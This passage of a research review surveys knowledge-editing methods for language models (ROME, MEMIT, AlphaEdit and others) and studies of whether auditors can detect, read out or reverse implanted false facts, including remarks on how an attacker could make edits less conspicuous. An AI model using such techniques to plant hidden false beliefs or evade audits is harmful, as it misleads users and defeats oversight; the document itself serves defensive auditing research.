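In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a much finer localization to address a fault in ROME and MEMIT, whose edits depend too heavily on the subject. For example, after ROME changed the actor Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher in LLaMA-2, the model also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic.

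Their method, FiNE, gives each MLP neuron a score for each token of the answer:

contribution = activation at the prompt's last token × push of the neuron's output weights towards the answer token

It selects the highest-scoring neurons for each answer token, leaving out the last few layers to protect fluency. It then learns a vector to add to the output weights of each selected neuron. A typical edit involves about 20 neurons, which in LLaMA-2-7B means changing fewer than 100,000 weights, compared with 45 million for ROME.

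Pan and colleagues tested the localization step by repeating the edits on randomly chosen neurons. In the table, "alias" refers to questions that use another name for the subject, and the last column shows how often the model's other answers about the subject stayed the same.

| Model | Neurons edited | Edit success | Success with alias | Other answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Selected | 99.8% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
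| GPT-J | Random | 85.6% | 60.8% | 85.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Selected | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Random | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Selected | 100.0% | 89.6% | 90.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Random | 100.0% | 79.0% | 84.1% |

Choosing the right neurons helps an edit carry over to other names for the subject, but it explains little of FiNE's main advantage over ROME, which is that it leaves more of the other answers unchanged. ROME left only 37 to 49 percent of them unchanged, whereas editing random neurons left at least 84 percent unchanged in every model. Most of that benefit seems to come from changing very few weights, wherever they are. In LLaMA-3-8B, every edit to random neurons also succeeded on the original prompt, much as a sceptic would expect.

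The neurons FiNE selects are mostly in the higher layers, whereas Guo and colleagues recommend early layers. FiNE's score is a form of output tracing because it measures how much each neuron directly contributes to the answer. The two methods may be finding different stages of recall, one that supplies the fact and one that expresses it. Pan and colleagues did not run the relearning test, which might have shown whether their edits leave the original fact intact in earlier layers.

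### Circuits

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looks at circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together carry out a task. It studied questions that need more than one fact, such as who is head of state in Fernando Santos's country of citizenship. If someone edits the model's belief about his citizenship, the answer to that question should change too, but with the editing method ROME it usually doesn't. On GPT-2 XL, edited models answered 61.5 percent of direct questions with the new fact but only 12.5 percent of questions that required a further step. The paper calls the results "orphaned facts".

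Zhao and colleagues' method starts with two prompts that differ only in the subject. It scores each connection in the model by multiplying the difference in its signal between the prompts by the answer's average sensitivity to that signal. It then keeps the few thousand highest-scoring connections and finetunes only the modules they join. In a test on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, finetuning the selected circuit gave 67.7 percent accuracy on multi-step questions, compared with 39.3 percent for the whole model, 26.0 percent for all MLPs and 15.1 percent for a random set of connections of equal size.

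This is the clearest result in favour of localization, because the selected circuit beat both random parts and the whole model by a wide margin. But GPT-2 Large has only 774 million parameters, and the advantage may shrink in larger models. CaKE, a rival method that trains on extra multi-step examples without mapping a circuit for each fact, trailed by 15 percentage points on GPT-2 Large but by only 3 on the larger GPT-J.

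*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) breaks circuits down further with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer using features of which only a few are active at once. A single feature often corresponds to one recognisable concept. SCAN stores its edits outside the model and adds a correction when a prompt activates the features recorded for an edited fact. After 1,000 successive CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, the edited model gave the new answer to 98.3 percent of paraphrased prompts, compared with 25.9 percent under AlphaEdit. Two other methods that leave the weights unchanged scored 0.7 and 32.5 percent, so leaving the weights unchanged doesn't by itself explain SCAN's advantage.

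The maps behind these edits are more useful to an auditor than the scores. In both models that Liu and colleagues mapped, the important features clustered in shallow layers at the last token of the subject and in middle-to-deep layers at the end of the prompt. Prompts about the native languages of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and Arend Lijphart, both Dutch speakers, activated the same late features for languages in general. Features specific to one fact were concentrated at the subject. In Qwen3-8B, the overlap between two prompts' subject features (shared features as a fraction of all features in either set) averaged 0.59 when one prompt paraphrased the other and 0.16 when the prompts were about different subjects.

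Finetuning can make a map of a model's circuits out of date. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B through finetuning and found that the attention components shifted drastically while the MLP components stayed relatively stable. They argue that localization before finetuning looks effective mainly because researchers have applied it to knowledge tasks, which depend on MLPs. Maps of where facts are stored should therefore hold up better than other maps, but an auditor would still do better to map the suspect model itself than to rely on a map of the model it was finetuned from.

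### From control to auditing

The step from editing to auditing draws on mechanistic anomaly detection, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as flagging cases where a model acts for abnormal reasons, even when nobody can fully describe those reasons. The paper also warns that researchers first need a reliable way to divide a network into separate mechanisms.

Changing the lookup layers changes the answer across several question formats, so the answer normally passes through those layers. Most facts presumably follow the same path, from lookup at the subject to extraction at the end of the prompt. An editor overrides the original fact without repeating the training that created this path. On this view, an implanted false answer therefore appears without the usual intermediate processing, which an auditor can measure without knowing whether the answer is true.

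The argument needs three premises:

1. Original facts share a route.
2. Implanted facts depart from it.
3. An auditor can see the departure without knowing which fact to check.

The shared route has the most support. Guo and colleagues found a similar lookup range in all three of their models, and Liu and colleagues found the same two clusters in both of theirs. Zhao and colleagues compared every pair of circuits for 200 multi-step questions (19,900 pairs) and found much more overlap than between random sets of components of the same size. That is a weak test, because any two questions in similar English would probably share some components. Most of this evidence is also averaged over many facts, and such averaging made causal tracing look more reliable than it was for single facts. An auditor needs to know how much the routes of ordinary facts vary, because if 1 percent were unusual, a scan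 of CounterFact's 21,919 records would produce about 220 false alarms.

A further probing experiment by Guo and colleagues provides the most relevant evidence on whether implanted facts depart from the route. They trained probes on athletes whose sports they had not changed, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by output tracing, the probes still detected the true sport in early layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100 percent, even though the model output the false one. An auditor would hope to find this kind of conflict between early layers and output. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes detected the false sport earlier and more consistently, and the conflict was much weaker. How far an implanted fact departs from the route therefore depends on how the attacker made the edit. Better localization could help attackers as well as auditors, since an edit that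 follows the normal mechanism leaves less of a conflict to detect. However, the experiment tested finetuning edits, not ROME or MEMIT.

The model's behaviour may also contain a sign of implanting. If a model states a fact but fails to reason with it, the fact is "orphaned", and someone may have inserted it. But language models also fail to combine facts they learned normally, so an auditor would need to know how often the suspect model fails with those. The method of Zhao and colleagues also weakens this sign, because it makes edited facts more usable in reasoning.

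None of the editing studies tests whether an auditor could spot a departure without a list of suspect facts. Guo and colleagues knew which athletes they had edited, and their probe only had to distinguish among three sports. Research on anomaly detection comes closer to such a test. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag inputs that a model processes very differently from those in a known environment. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

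Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the input, by measuring how far a set of trusted samples can explain a given output. They report an average defence score of 0.93 on image models, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. Their method also improved on earlier ones for several types of backdoor in language models, including models trained to hide the anomaly. An implanted fact is harder to detect in one respect, because an ordinary question about the subject brings it out without a special trigger, so the auditor has fewer clearly normal cases of the same behaviour for comparison.

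### Robust editing is still not detection

The editing results do not establish that better localization gives better audits, because finding where a change works is not the same as telling an inserted fact from a learned one. In experiments by Boglioni and colleagues, knowing the right weights made deletion work, but a classifier could barely find signs of the restricted training. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) also gives a reason to doubt that localization improves control. In its controlled experiments, effective unlearning did not depend on changing one particular set of parameters, much as Wang and Veitch found for truthfulness.

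Supporters have to concede that none of the editing scores is a detection rate, but they can reply that detection needs a baseline, which editing experiments help to establish. Output tracing would have sent an auditor to layers that express the fact, where an edited and an unedited model may both look normal. Changes to the lookup layers carry over to new question formats, which is a reason to take measurements there. The failed classifier is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it inspected the weights, while the argument about unusual routes concerns how the model processes a particular fact. A change that is invisible in the weights might still show up in that processing.

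A harder problem for supporters is that standard editors already write close to the lookup layers. Guo and colleagues place lookup in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B, and MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. Both models have 28 layers. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it makes it unlikely that an auditor will find these edits in an obviously wrong part of the network. If auditors can recognise ROME and MEMIT edits, they are more likely to do so by the size or shape of what the edits add.

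## Do direct weight edits leave a mark that can be found?

A ROME edit often leaves a clear mark in the weights that an auditor may be able to see without the original model. How clear the mark is depends on the model and even more on the editing method. Most of the evidence comes from two papers by overlapping teams. Youssef and colleagues examine the edited matrix in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) investigate whether edits of different facts depend on the same weights in *One Mask to Rule Them All*.

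### Why an edit can stand out

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple ones:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term, or component, is a rank-one matrix, like the change that ROME makes. The vectors u and v in each term have length 1, so the number σ in front, called a singular value, gives the component's size. The components come in order of size, largest first.

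A ROME edit adds one more rank-one matrix to the sum. If the largest component of the original matrix has size 10 and the edit has size 40, the largest component of the edited matrix must have a size between 30 and 50, and no other component can exceed 10. The largest component is then at least three times as large as any other, and it points in roughly the same direction as the edit. An edit of size 5 would instead be spread across several components, and none of them would stand out. An auditor can compute the decomposition from the edited matrix alone.

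Youssef and colleagues expected real edits to be large, because an edit has to make the new object dominate the model's answer. They tested this by comparing the direction of each component with that of the true change, where a score of 1 means the same direction. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component scored 0.98, so it had almost the same direction as the edit. In GPT-J, the first two components scored 0.77 and 0.45. In Llama 3 (8B), no component scored above 0.37, and the resemblance was spread over the first four. Qwen2.5 (7B) showed a pattern like GPT-J's, with lower scores. The mark was much clearer in the two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

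### Finding the edited layer

A simpler check compares the rows of a matrix with each other. Every row of a ROME update is a multiple of the same vector, so the edit shifts each row either in that vector's direction or in the opposite one. In the two GPT models, more than 80 percent of the rows shift in the same direction, which makes them more alike.

Youssef and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between all pairs of rows in the edited weight matrix. In GPT-2 XL, it rose from 0.00009 before editing to between 0.0055 and 0.018 afterwards, depending on the relation. In GPT-J, it rose from 0.0002 to between 0.0016 and 0.0053. The edited values are small but far above those of the unedited matrices in any layer. An auditor without a clean copy of a suspect GPT model could therefore compare its layers and pick out the one with unusually high similarity.

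The check fails on Llama 3 because about half of the rows move one way and half the other, so the effects cancel in the average and the similarity does not rise noticeably.

Another test in the same paper did show a difference between edited and unedited matrices on Llama 3. The researchers gave each model 100 random Wikipedia passages and had it write five more tokens. They repeated this while removing more of the largest components from one matrix each time, up to fifteen, and counted how many different continuations each passage produced. With GPT-J the average was 1.37 for an unedited matrix and 2.46 for an edited one. With Llama 3 it was 1.36 and 1.84. The largest components of an edited matrix evidently affect even text unrelated to the edited fact.

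This test is attractive for auditing because it needs no list of suspect facts. But the results are averages, and the paper does not report rates of correct detections and false alarms. To use the test on Llama 3, an auditor would need to know how often an unedited matrix reaches 1.84.

### Reading the new answer from the matrix

Once an auditor has the edited matrix, the next task is to work out the content of the edit. Youssef and colleagues propose a method for this called EditScope. It keeps the text fixed and takes the edited matrix as the input, whereas a language model normally runs varying text through fixed weights.

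1. The auditor makes many edits with known new objects and saves the edited matrix from each.
2. The model receives five invented tokens, represented by random vectors, as its only text. These never change.
3. The auditor inserts one saved matrix at a time and trains the other weights of a single layer until the model outputs the object of that edit, such as "Sweden".
4. The auditor inserts the suspect matrix and reads the output.

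The researchers trained EditScope on 600 edited matrices covering 20 relations. On new ROME edits from the same relations, it identified the right object 99.4 percent of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91.2 percent for Qwen2.5. Its lowest accuracy on ROME-type edits was 88.5 percent, for r-ROME (a later variant) on Qwen2.5. EditScope also generalised to 11 relations absent from the training set, with accuracy above 85 percent. The researchers attribute the result mainly to overfitting by the editor, which makes the new object far more probable than it needs to be.

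They also trained a simple classifier to predict the relation. It picked the right one of 30 relations for 65 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL and 27 percent in Llama 3, compared with about 4 percent for guessing. Neither tool identifies the subject. An auditor who had recovered "is located in" and "Sweden" would still need to work out what the edit falsely located there.

EditScope also requires more than its description suggests. It has to be given the edited matrix, so another method must find the layer first. And because it is trained only on edited matrices, it can't determine whether a matrix contains an edit, and would presumably still name an object if given an unedited one.

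The 600 training examples are a bigger problem because in the experiments they all came from editing the same clean model. Subtracting any one of them from the suspect matrix would leave only two edits, one of which the auditor already knows. An auditor with these examples therefore effectively has the original matrix. An auditor without a clean copy would have to make the practice edits on the suspect model or a relative of it, and the reported accuracies do not cover that case.

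### Removing the largest components

If an edit is in the largest components, deleting them should undo it. Youssef and colleagues rebuilt each edited matrix without its few largest components, which requires no training and no knowledge of the edit. They counted an answer as restored when the model's next token matched the original model's. The table shows the best result for each model beside EditScope's accuracy.

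| Editing method | Model | New object named by EditScope | Original answer restored | Components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 11 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 14 |
| ROME | Llama 3 | 96.5% | 80.0% | 15 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 | 91.2% | 62.9% | 10 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 74.4% | 1 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | 71.0% | 1 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 | 91.2% | 54.9% | 33 |
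| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 74.8% | 54 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% | 475 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 | 2.8% | 64% | 2,162 |

The ROME rows agree with the measurements of direction. Removing a single component restored 87 percent of the original answers in GPT-2 XL but only 5 percent in Llama 3, where the edit is spread over several components. Removing an edit was also easier than recovering what it had replaced. In GPT-J, the new object survived in under 3 percent of cases, but a fifth of the original answers were not restored. Some failures are trivial, such as a GPT-2 XL example in which the repaired model wrote "footballer" where the original had written "soccer player".

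The researchers found the best number of components by comparing results with the original model, which an auditor without that model cannot do. This limitation matters a great deal for AlphaEdit but little for ROME edits in the GPT models, where results hardly improve after the third component.

Removing fifteen components from the edited matrix in Llama 3 did not measurably lower the model's scores on six standard language tests. This is a little surprising because *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links the dominant components of the same model's MLP matrices to its general abilities, and argues that long series of edits ruin a model by corrupting those components. Perhaps the loss from a single matrix is too small to show up on these tests.

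The last six rows of the table bear on the dispute over localization because they show that the visibility of an edit depends on the size and direction of the change, and hardly at all on whether the editor targeted the stored fact. MEND does not look for where a fact is stored, yet EditScope reads its edits almost perfectly, and deleting one component removes nearly all of those edits. AlphaEdit targets layers thought to store facts, and EditScope almost never reads its edits.

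AlphaEdit leaves a faint mark because the projection that protects other facts also makes the change less pronounced and keeps it out of the largest components. To undo the edits, the researchers had to delete about 30 percent of all components in GPT-2 XL and more than half in Llama 3. An auditor who knows only the ROME results could therefore mistake an edited matrix for a clean one because it has no outlying component.

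### One mask for many edits

The decomposition treats each edit separately. Holmov and colleagues looked for something edits have in common. They trained a single mask to work on 3,000 different ROME edits by deleting the weights at the same positions in each edited matrix. Training favoured masks that made the original object more probable than the new one and kept the model's other output close to that of the original model, and it penalised masks that deleted more than a tenth of the weights. If each edit depended on different weights, no single mask could work well on all of them.

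On GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10 percent of the edited matrix reversed 82 percent of 1,700 edits not used to train it, meaning that the original object became more probable than the new one. On the stricter test of matching the original model's top answer, the figure was 77 percent. Results were similar on Llama 3.2 (3B), while Qwen2.5 needed a 15 percent mask to reverse 68 percent of edits. MEMIT changes several layers, but masking 4.5 percent of just one of them in GPT-2 XL reversed 74 percent of unseen edits.

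The researchers' comparisons suggest that reversing an edit depends on which weights are deleted, and that deleting just any tenth of the matrix would not be enough. When they instead deleted the largest weights in the edited matrix, they had to remove about 40 percent of the matrix to reverse 90 percent of edits in GPT-2 XL. The mask in that model tended to remove weights that ROME had changed little, rather than the ones it had changed most. The average change at masked positions was a tenth of the average for the whole matrix. Many of the deletions fell in a few of the 1,600 output dimensions, and in one of these the mask removed three quarters of the weights.

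Holmov and colleagues also applied the finished mask before editing the model with ROME. ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that edits need the masked weights, which holds for most edits but not all, since more than a third still succeeded. ROME is also not built to work around blocked weights, and an editor designed to do so might succeed more often.

The mask has drawbacks as a tool for auditors. ROME had raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it only to 25.7. The mask was also less reliable for relations absent from its training, reversing 77 percent of such edits in GPT-2 XL and 59 percent in Llama 3.2. Its training used thousands of known edits and the original model's output, so it is more useful for studying how edits work than for finding one in a model of unknown history.

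### How an edit overrides a fact stored elsewhere

The sceptics' experiments did not explain how an edit to one layer can override a fact that tracing locates in different layers. Hase's team suspected that the edited layer outweighs the others, but did not test this.

Holmov and colleagues studied edited models with the logit lens, which converts internal states into scores for possible next words. They used it to measure how much each attention and MLP sublayer adds to the score of a given answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer added 4.55 to the score of the newly implanted answer, about 35 times the normal contribution of 0.13. Attention sublayers in the following layers also added far more than usual. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer added modestly more than usual, but the contribution of attention rose sharply in layers 19 to 21.

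Later MLP layers, in contrast, behaved much as they had before the edit. The researchers infer that these layers still process the original fact while attention carries the new answer past them. When the researchers applied the mask, the surge in attention disappeared and the original answer usually returned. In their account, ROME and MEMIT draw excess attention to the edited signal, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

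An edit that works by suppression does not have to change the layers where the old fact is stored, whether there is one or ten. It only has to add a strong enough signal early enough for later attention layers to pick it up. This would help explain why Hase's team found that tracing a stored fact is a poor guide to where an edit can succeed. If so, their finding gives less reason for pessimism about audits, because an auditor can also measure the excess signal that lets an edit work far from the stored fact.

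The explanation is partly an inference. Holmov and colleagues did not trace individual facts or compare edits at many layers, so they did not observe the mechanism in the cases that make up the puzzle. The logit lens also gives only indirect evidence of what attention sublayers attend to, because it measures what they add to an answer.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) reported similar results in *The Anatomy of an Edit*. They compared successful edits with failed ones and found that attention in the middle and late layers mainly promotes the new answer. In their analysis, MLP layers and attention together suppress the original fact, whereas Holmov's team found that later MLP layers behaved much as before. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) had already described excess attention to the edited subject, but as a side effect that spoils other answers.

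The behaviour of edited models also suggests that the old fact survives. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that models which pass the usual tests of an edit return to their original answer when certain text precedes the question. The paper traces this partly to later attention modules that bring the original knowledge back to the end of the prompt. This could help auditors, because a model that still holds the true answer may give it under the right prompt. But to find that prompt, an auditor needs some idea of which fact to ask about.

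### Shortcuts instead of beliefs

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion from behaviour alone. It compares editing to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes a tiny, meaningless change to an input to force a chosen output. An editing method also looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen answer. Its objective doesn't require the change to reflect the meaning of the sentence, so the edit may only link a subject to a word.

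To test this, they used nine locate-and-edit methods to write 2,000 facts into Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, then added "not" to the prompts. One edit changed the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. A model that had learned this should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On a version of CounterFact, the edited Llama 3 models gave the new answer to at least 95 percent of ordinary prompts, and still gave it to between 67 and 77 percent of negated ones. Putting "not" in the edit itself also made little difference. After an edit to "is not English", the models usually completed the plain sentence with "English".

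The researchers also asked the edited models to judge the new facts true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 gave the new answer 93.4 percent of the time on the CounterFact data but judged the matching statement correctly only 37.3 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Many of these edits therefore changed an answer without implanting a belief that holds across tasks.

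The paper overstates its case when it says that all nine methods collapse under negation on all four datasets. On WikiCounterfact, the edited Llama 3 models gave the new answer to only 4 to 8 percent of negated prompts. Some of the apparent failures on the other datasets may also not be real. Before the edit, "not English" was already a true description of a French speaker's mother language, so a model that had kept its old knowledge might produce it too. The true-or-false test avoids this problem and is the stronger evidence.

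Liu and colleagues did not look inside the models, so the shortcut remains a hypothesis. It fits the findings on excess attention well, because a strong signal attached to the subject would favour the new object regardless of the rest of the sentence. If the hypothesis is right, these edits are weak as beliefs and visible in the weights for the same reason. An edit that changed the model's knowledge more thoroughly might be harder to detect.

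### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Deleting the largest components removes every edit in a matrix, including honest corrections. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to remove only selected edits. They assume that someone has already identified the harmful edits and that the original model is unavailable.

Their method attaches an adjustable gate to every entry of the largest components' singular vectors. A gate near 1 leaves the entry almost unchanged, and a gate near 0 shrinks it almost to zero. The gates are trained on paraphrased questions about the chosen facts. The original answers are unavailable, so the method uses the output of the model with all the largest components removed as a stand-in. A penalty limits how much the gates affect the model at any token other than the last one of the subject,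 where locate-and-edit methods write their changes.

In the main test, the researchers made 100 edits and tried to reverse 50 of them. With ROME on GPT-2 XL and CounterFact facts, the model's next token matched the original model's for 96 percent of the targeted facts, up from 21 percent before the reversal. For the other 50 edits, it matched the edited model's in 74 percent of cases. On Llama 3, the method restored the original model's next token less often, for 76 percent of the targeted facts with ROME, 59 percent with MEMIT and 50 percent with AlphaEdit. For the edits the researchers did not try to reverse, the next token matched the edited model's in 84, 55 and 57 percent of cases, respectively.

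A simpler method, using AlphaEdit to write the stand-in answers back over the chosen facts, often did as well as the gates. On CounterFact, it preserved more of the remaining edits than the gates did in all of these cases. The gates had a clear advantage mainly on the zsRE questions. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, they preserved 77 percent of the remaining edits on those questions, compared with 47 percent for the AlphaEdit method.

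The more interesting result for auditing is that the edits could be separated. Jiang and colleagues conclude that each edit occupies a sparse set of entries within the largest components, and that a moderate number of edits do not overlap much. An auditor might therefore still be able to recover fifty edits one by one from a single matrix. However, their gates found the right entries only because the researchers supplied the facts, so the experiment tests how to repair edits that have already been detected.

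### Locating the change rather than the belief

All these methods locate the modification rather than the belief. The decomposition finds what an editor added to a matrix, and it works the same way wherever the model stored the original fact. An auditor can read "Sweden" from an edited matrix without knowing which layers once supplied "Spain". None of these searches uses causal tracing. Research on localization helps at most by narrowing the search to the one matrix in each layer that such editors change.

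The sceptics can therefore be right about causal tracing while the supporters are right that an implanted fact can look different inside the model. It looks different because the editing procedure leaves traces. An honest correction made with ROME leaves the same kind of mark as sabotage, so the mark is evidence that someone edited the model, but not that the edited fact is false. A false belief learned from ordinary training text would presumably leave no such mark.

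An auditor who has a copy of the original model can recover more about an edit. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difference between the weights before and after editing. In ROME, this difference contains the key of the edited subject, distorted by a known matrix, C. Multiplying by C removes the distortion, and the auditor can then check which subject on a list of candidates produces a matching key. A similar procedure works for batches of edits. With 10 to 100 edits at a time, it identified between 93 and 100 percent of the subjects, and AlphaEdit edits were about as easy to identify as MEMIT edits. AlphaEdit's faint mark therefore protects only against auditors who don't have the original weights. The paper also shows that an editor can change the update to make it unclear what was edited.

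The experiments on edited matrices examined them straight after editing, but a model in use may have been trained further since. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that an edit alters a model's internal activity mainly from the edited layer onwards, while finetuning causes larger changes across more layers and can overwrite the edit's effect. That result is about activity, and the mark in the weights might last longer than the effect or fade sooner. An auditor examining a model that was finetuned after an edit would need to know which.

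## Can an auditor tell an edited fact from an original one?

An auditor with a list of suspect facts, such as claims about an election, could check the model's answers against a reliable source. But ordinary models also give many false answers, and a fact check can't show whether an error was learned in training or inserted by someone. It is also of little use when sources disagree. A detector of edited facts would help in both cases, provided it rarely flags original facts as edited.

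### The DEED study

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed this task in *Has this Fact been Edited?* and called it DEED, short for detecting knowledge edits. They edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN. Like MEND, MALMEN trains auxiliary networks to compute the weight changes, but it is designed to make many edits at once. The researchers attempted 1,000 edits for each combination of model, method and dataset (CounterFact or zsRE) and kept those that also worked on a paraphrased prompt, which left between 127 and 878 per combination.

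The detector works in three steps:

1. It puts the fact to the edited model in a paraphrase, because an auditor would not know the attacker's wording.
2. It records two features: the final layer's hidden state (its internal vector) at the last token of the prompt, and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token.
3. It passes both to an AdaBoost classifier, a series of simple decision trees in which each new tree concentrates on the examples that earlier trees got wrong.

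Each classifier learned from 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. As a control, the researchers trained classifiers on the same facts in the models before editing. These scored between 46 and 50 percent, about the same as guessing, so the content of the facts did not reveal which ones would be edited.

The scores are F1 scores, computed from precision (the share of flagged facts that really were edited) and recall (the share of edited facts that the detector flagged):

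F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Editing method | Model | zsRE, both features | zsRE, probabilities only | CounterFact, both features | CounterFact, probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-J | 98.0 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 89.2 |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 96.6 | 92.3 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 88.7 | 86.7 | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 74.2 | 67.5 | 74.5 | 76.2 |
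| MEND | GPT-J | 81.4 | 81.9 | 59.4 | 76.5 |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL | 72.5 | 75.7 | 53.6 | 73.0 |
| MALMEN | GPT-J | 76.0 | 74.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| MALMEN | GPT-2 XL | 70.4 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 65.6 |

Half the facts in each test were edited, so a detector that flagged every fact would have an F1 score of 66.7. Against that baseline, the ROME results are excellent and the MEMIT results on GPT-J are good, but several others are poor. Some detectors with higher scores also raised many false alarms. For MEND on GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, dropping the hidden states raised F1 from 53.6 to 73.0, but the precision of 60.7 percent and recall of 91.5 percent imply that the detector also flagged about 59 percent of the unedited facts.

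### Why a new answer stands out

The detector works best when the edited model gives its new answer a much higher probability than models usually give to facts. Holmov and colleagues measured these probabilities on 1,000 CounterFact facts. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045. After ROME edits, it gave the new answers an average of 0.866. After MEMIT edits, the average was lower, at 0.614, which fits MEMIT's lower detection scores.

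The editing objective explains the excess. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) points out that all the main editing methods maximise the probability of the new answer given the prompt, usually from very few examples. An edit can achieve this by merely linking the subject to the new words. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, for example, a model may answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college Microsoft's founder attended.

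On such two-step questions, GPT-J gave the edit's new object an average probability of 0.27 percent before a ROME edit and 41.03 percent after it, even though the new object was the wrong answer. On questions about other properties of the same subject, the average rose from 0.63 to 54.15 percent. On questions about the same property of other subjects, it reached only 2.51 percent with ROME but 13.33 percent with MEND. That difference helps explain why MEND edits are harder to detect. Youssef and colleagues also noticed that MEND raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, which narrows the gap in confidence that a detector relies on.

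Editing need not make a model overconfident. Zhang and colleagues added a constraint that makes the edited model process the new fact more like an unedited model that has just read it in the prompt. This lowered ROME's figure on two-step questions from 41.03 to 11.12 percent, while the correct answer remained about as likely as before. An attacker could use the same constraint to make an edit less conspicuous. The DEED study did not test such edits.

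The signal may also be weaker in newer models. In LLaMA-3.2, Holmov and colleagues found that ROME raised the average probability by only about a third of a standard deviation, compared with almost four in GPT-2 XL. The LLaMA probabilities were below 0.001 even after successful edits, which is strangely low for a model's preferred answer. So part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured the probabilities.

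A detector may also mistake familiar facts for edited ones. GPT-2 XL had low confidence in most of the original CounterFact answers, so a detector trained on such facts may learn to treat high confidence as a sign of editing. It might then flag the fact that Paris is the capital of France as edited. An auditor would need to measure the false-alarm rate for familiar facts separately.

Youssef and colleagues ran one harder test, in which every edited fact had an unedited counterpart with the same object. For example, an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Berlin might be paired with the unedited fact that Marlene Dietrich was born in Berlin. For MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the detector's F1 fell from 88.7 to 71.3 on zsRE and from 77.9 to 72.8 on CounterFact. The detector had evidently benefited from differences between the answers in the easier test, particularly on zsRE.

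### Related models and other datasets

A detector that needs 63 known edits in the suspect model is of little use to an auditor who has just downloaded that model. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained detectors on their own edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, then applied them to edited versions of two related models that had been further trained to follow instructions. This auditor needs the public base model but no known edits in the suspect one.

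The F1 scores stayed high. For ROME on zsRE, they fell from 98.0 to 91.1 with GPT-J's relative and from 96.6 to 95.0 with GPT-2 XL's. On CounterFact, the MEMIT and MALMEN scores rose slightly. But the edits came after the instruction tuning, so the results do not show whether a detector would still recognise an edit made before further training.

The researchers next changed the dataset as well, training detectors on one and testing them on the other. F1 scores stayed between 82.7 and 90.8 for ROME edits and between 70.4 and 76.8 for MEMIT edits. But for MALMEN, detectors trained on zsRE scored only 25.9 on CounterFact edits in GPT-J's relative and 6.8 in GPT-2 XL's. A detector with an F1 of 6.8 finds fewer than 4 in 100 edited facts, unless its precision is worse than chance. The researchers suggest that MALMEN makes subtle changes that differ between datasets, so what a detector learns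 from one is of little use on the other.

### Unfamiliar editing methods

The auditor knew the editing method in all of these tests. Youssef and colleagues state this as a limitation, along with the need for access to hidden states or output probabilities. They also left out facts implanted by finetuning and did not examine whether a detector could tell that a model had been edited at all. The detector also needs a list of candidate facts, unlike the methods that recover edits from the weights.

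More recent work suggests that detection depends heavily on knowing which editing method was used. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled a benchmark of malicious edits that covers misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour. In a preliminary analysis on GPT-2 XL, they trained a detector like the one in the DEED study, and it recognised ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy. They conclude that such detectors need training for each method and "do not generalize well to unseen editing strategies".

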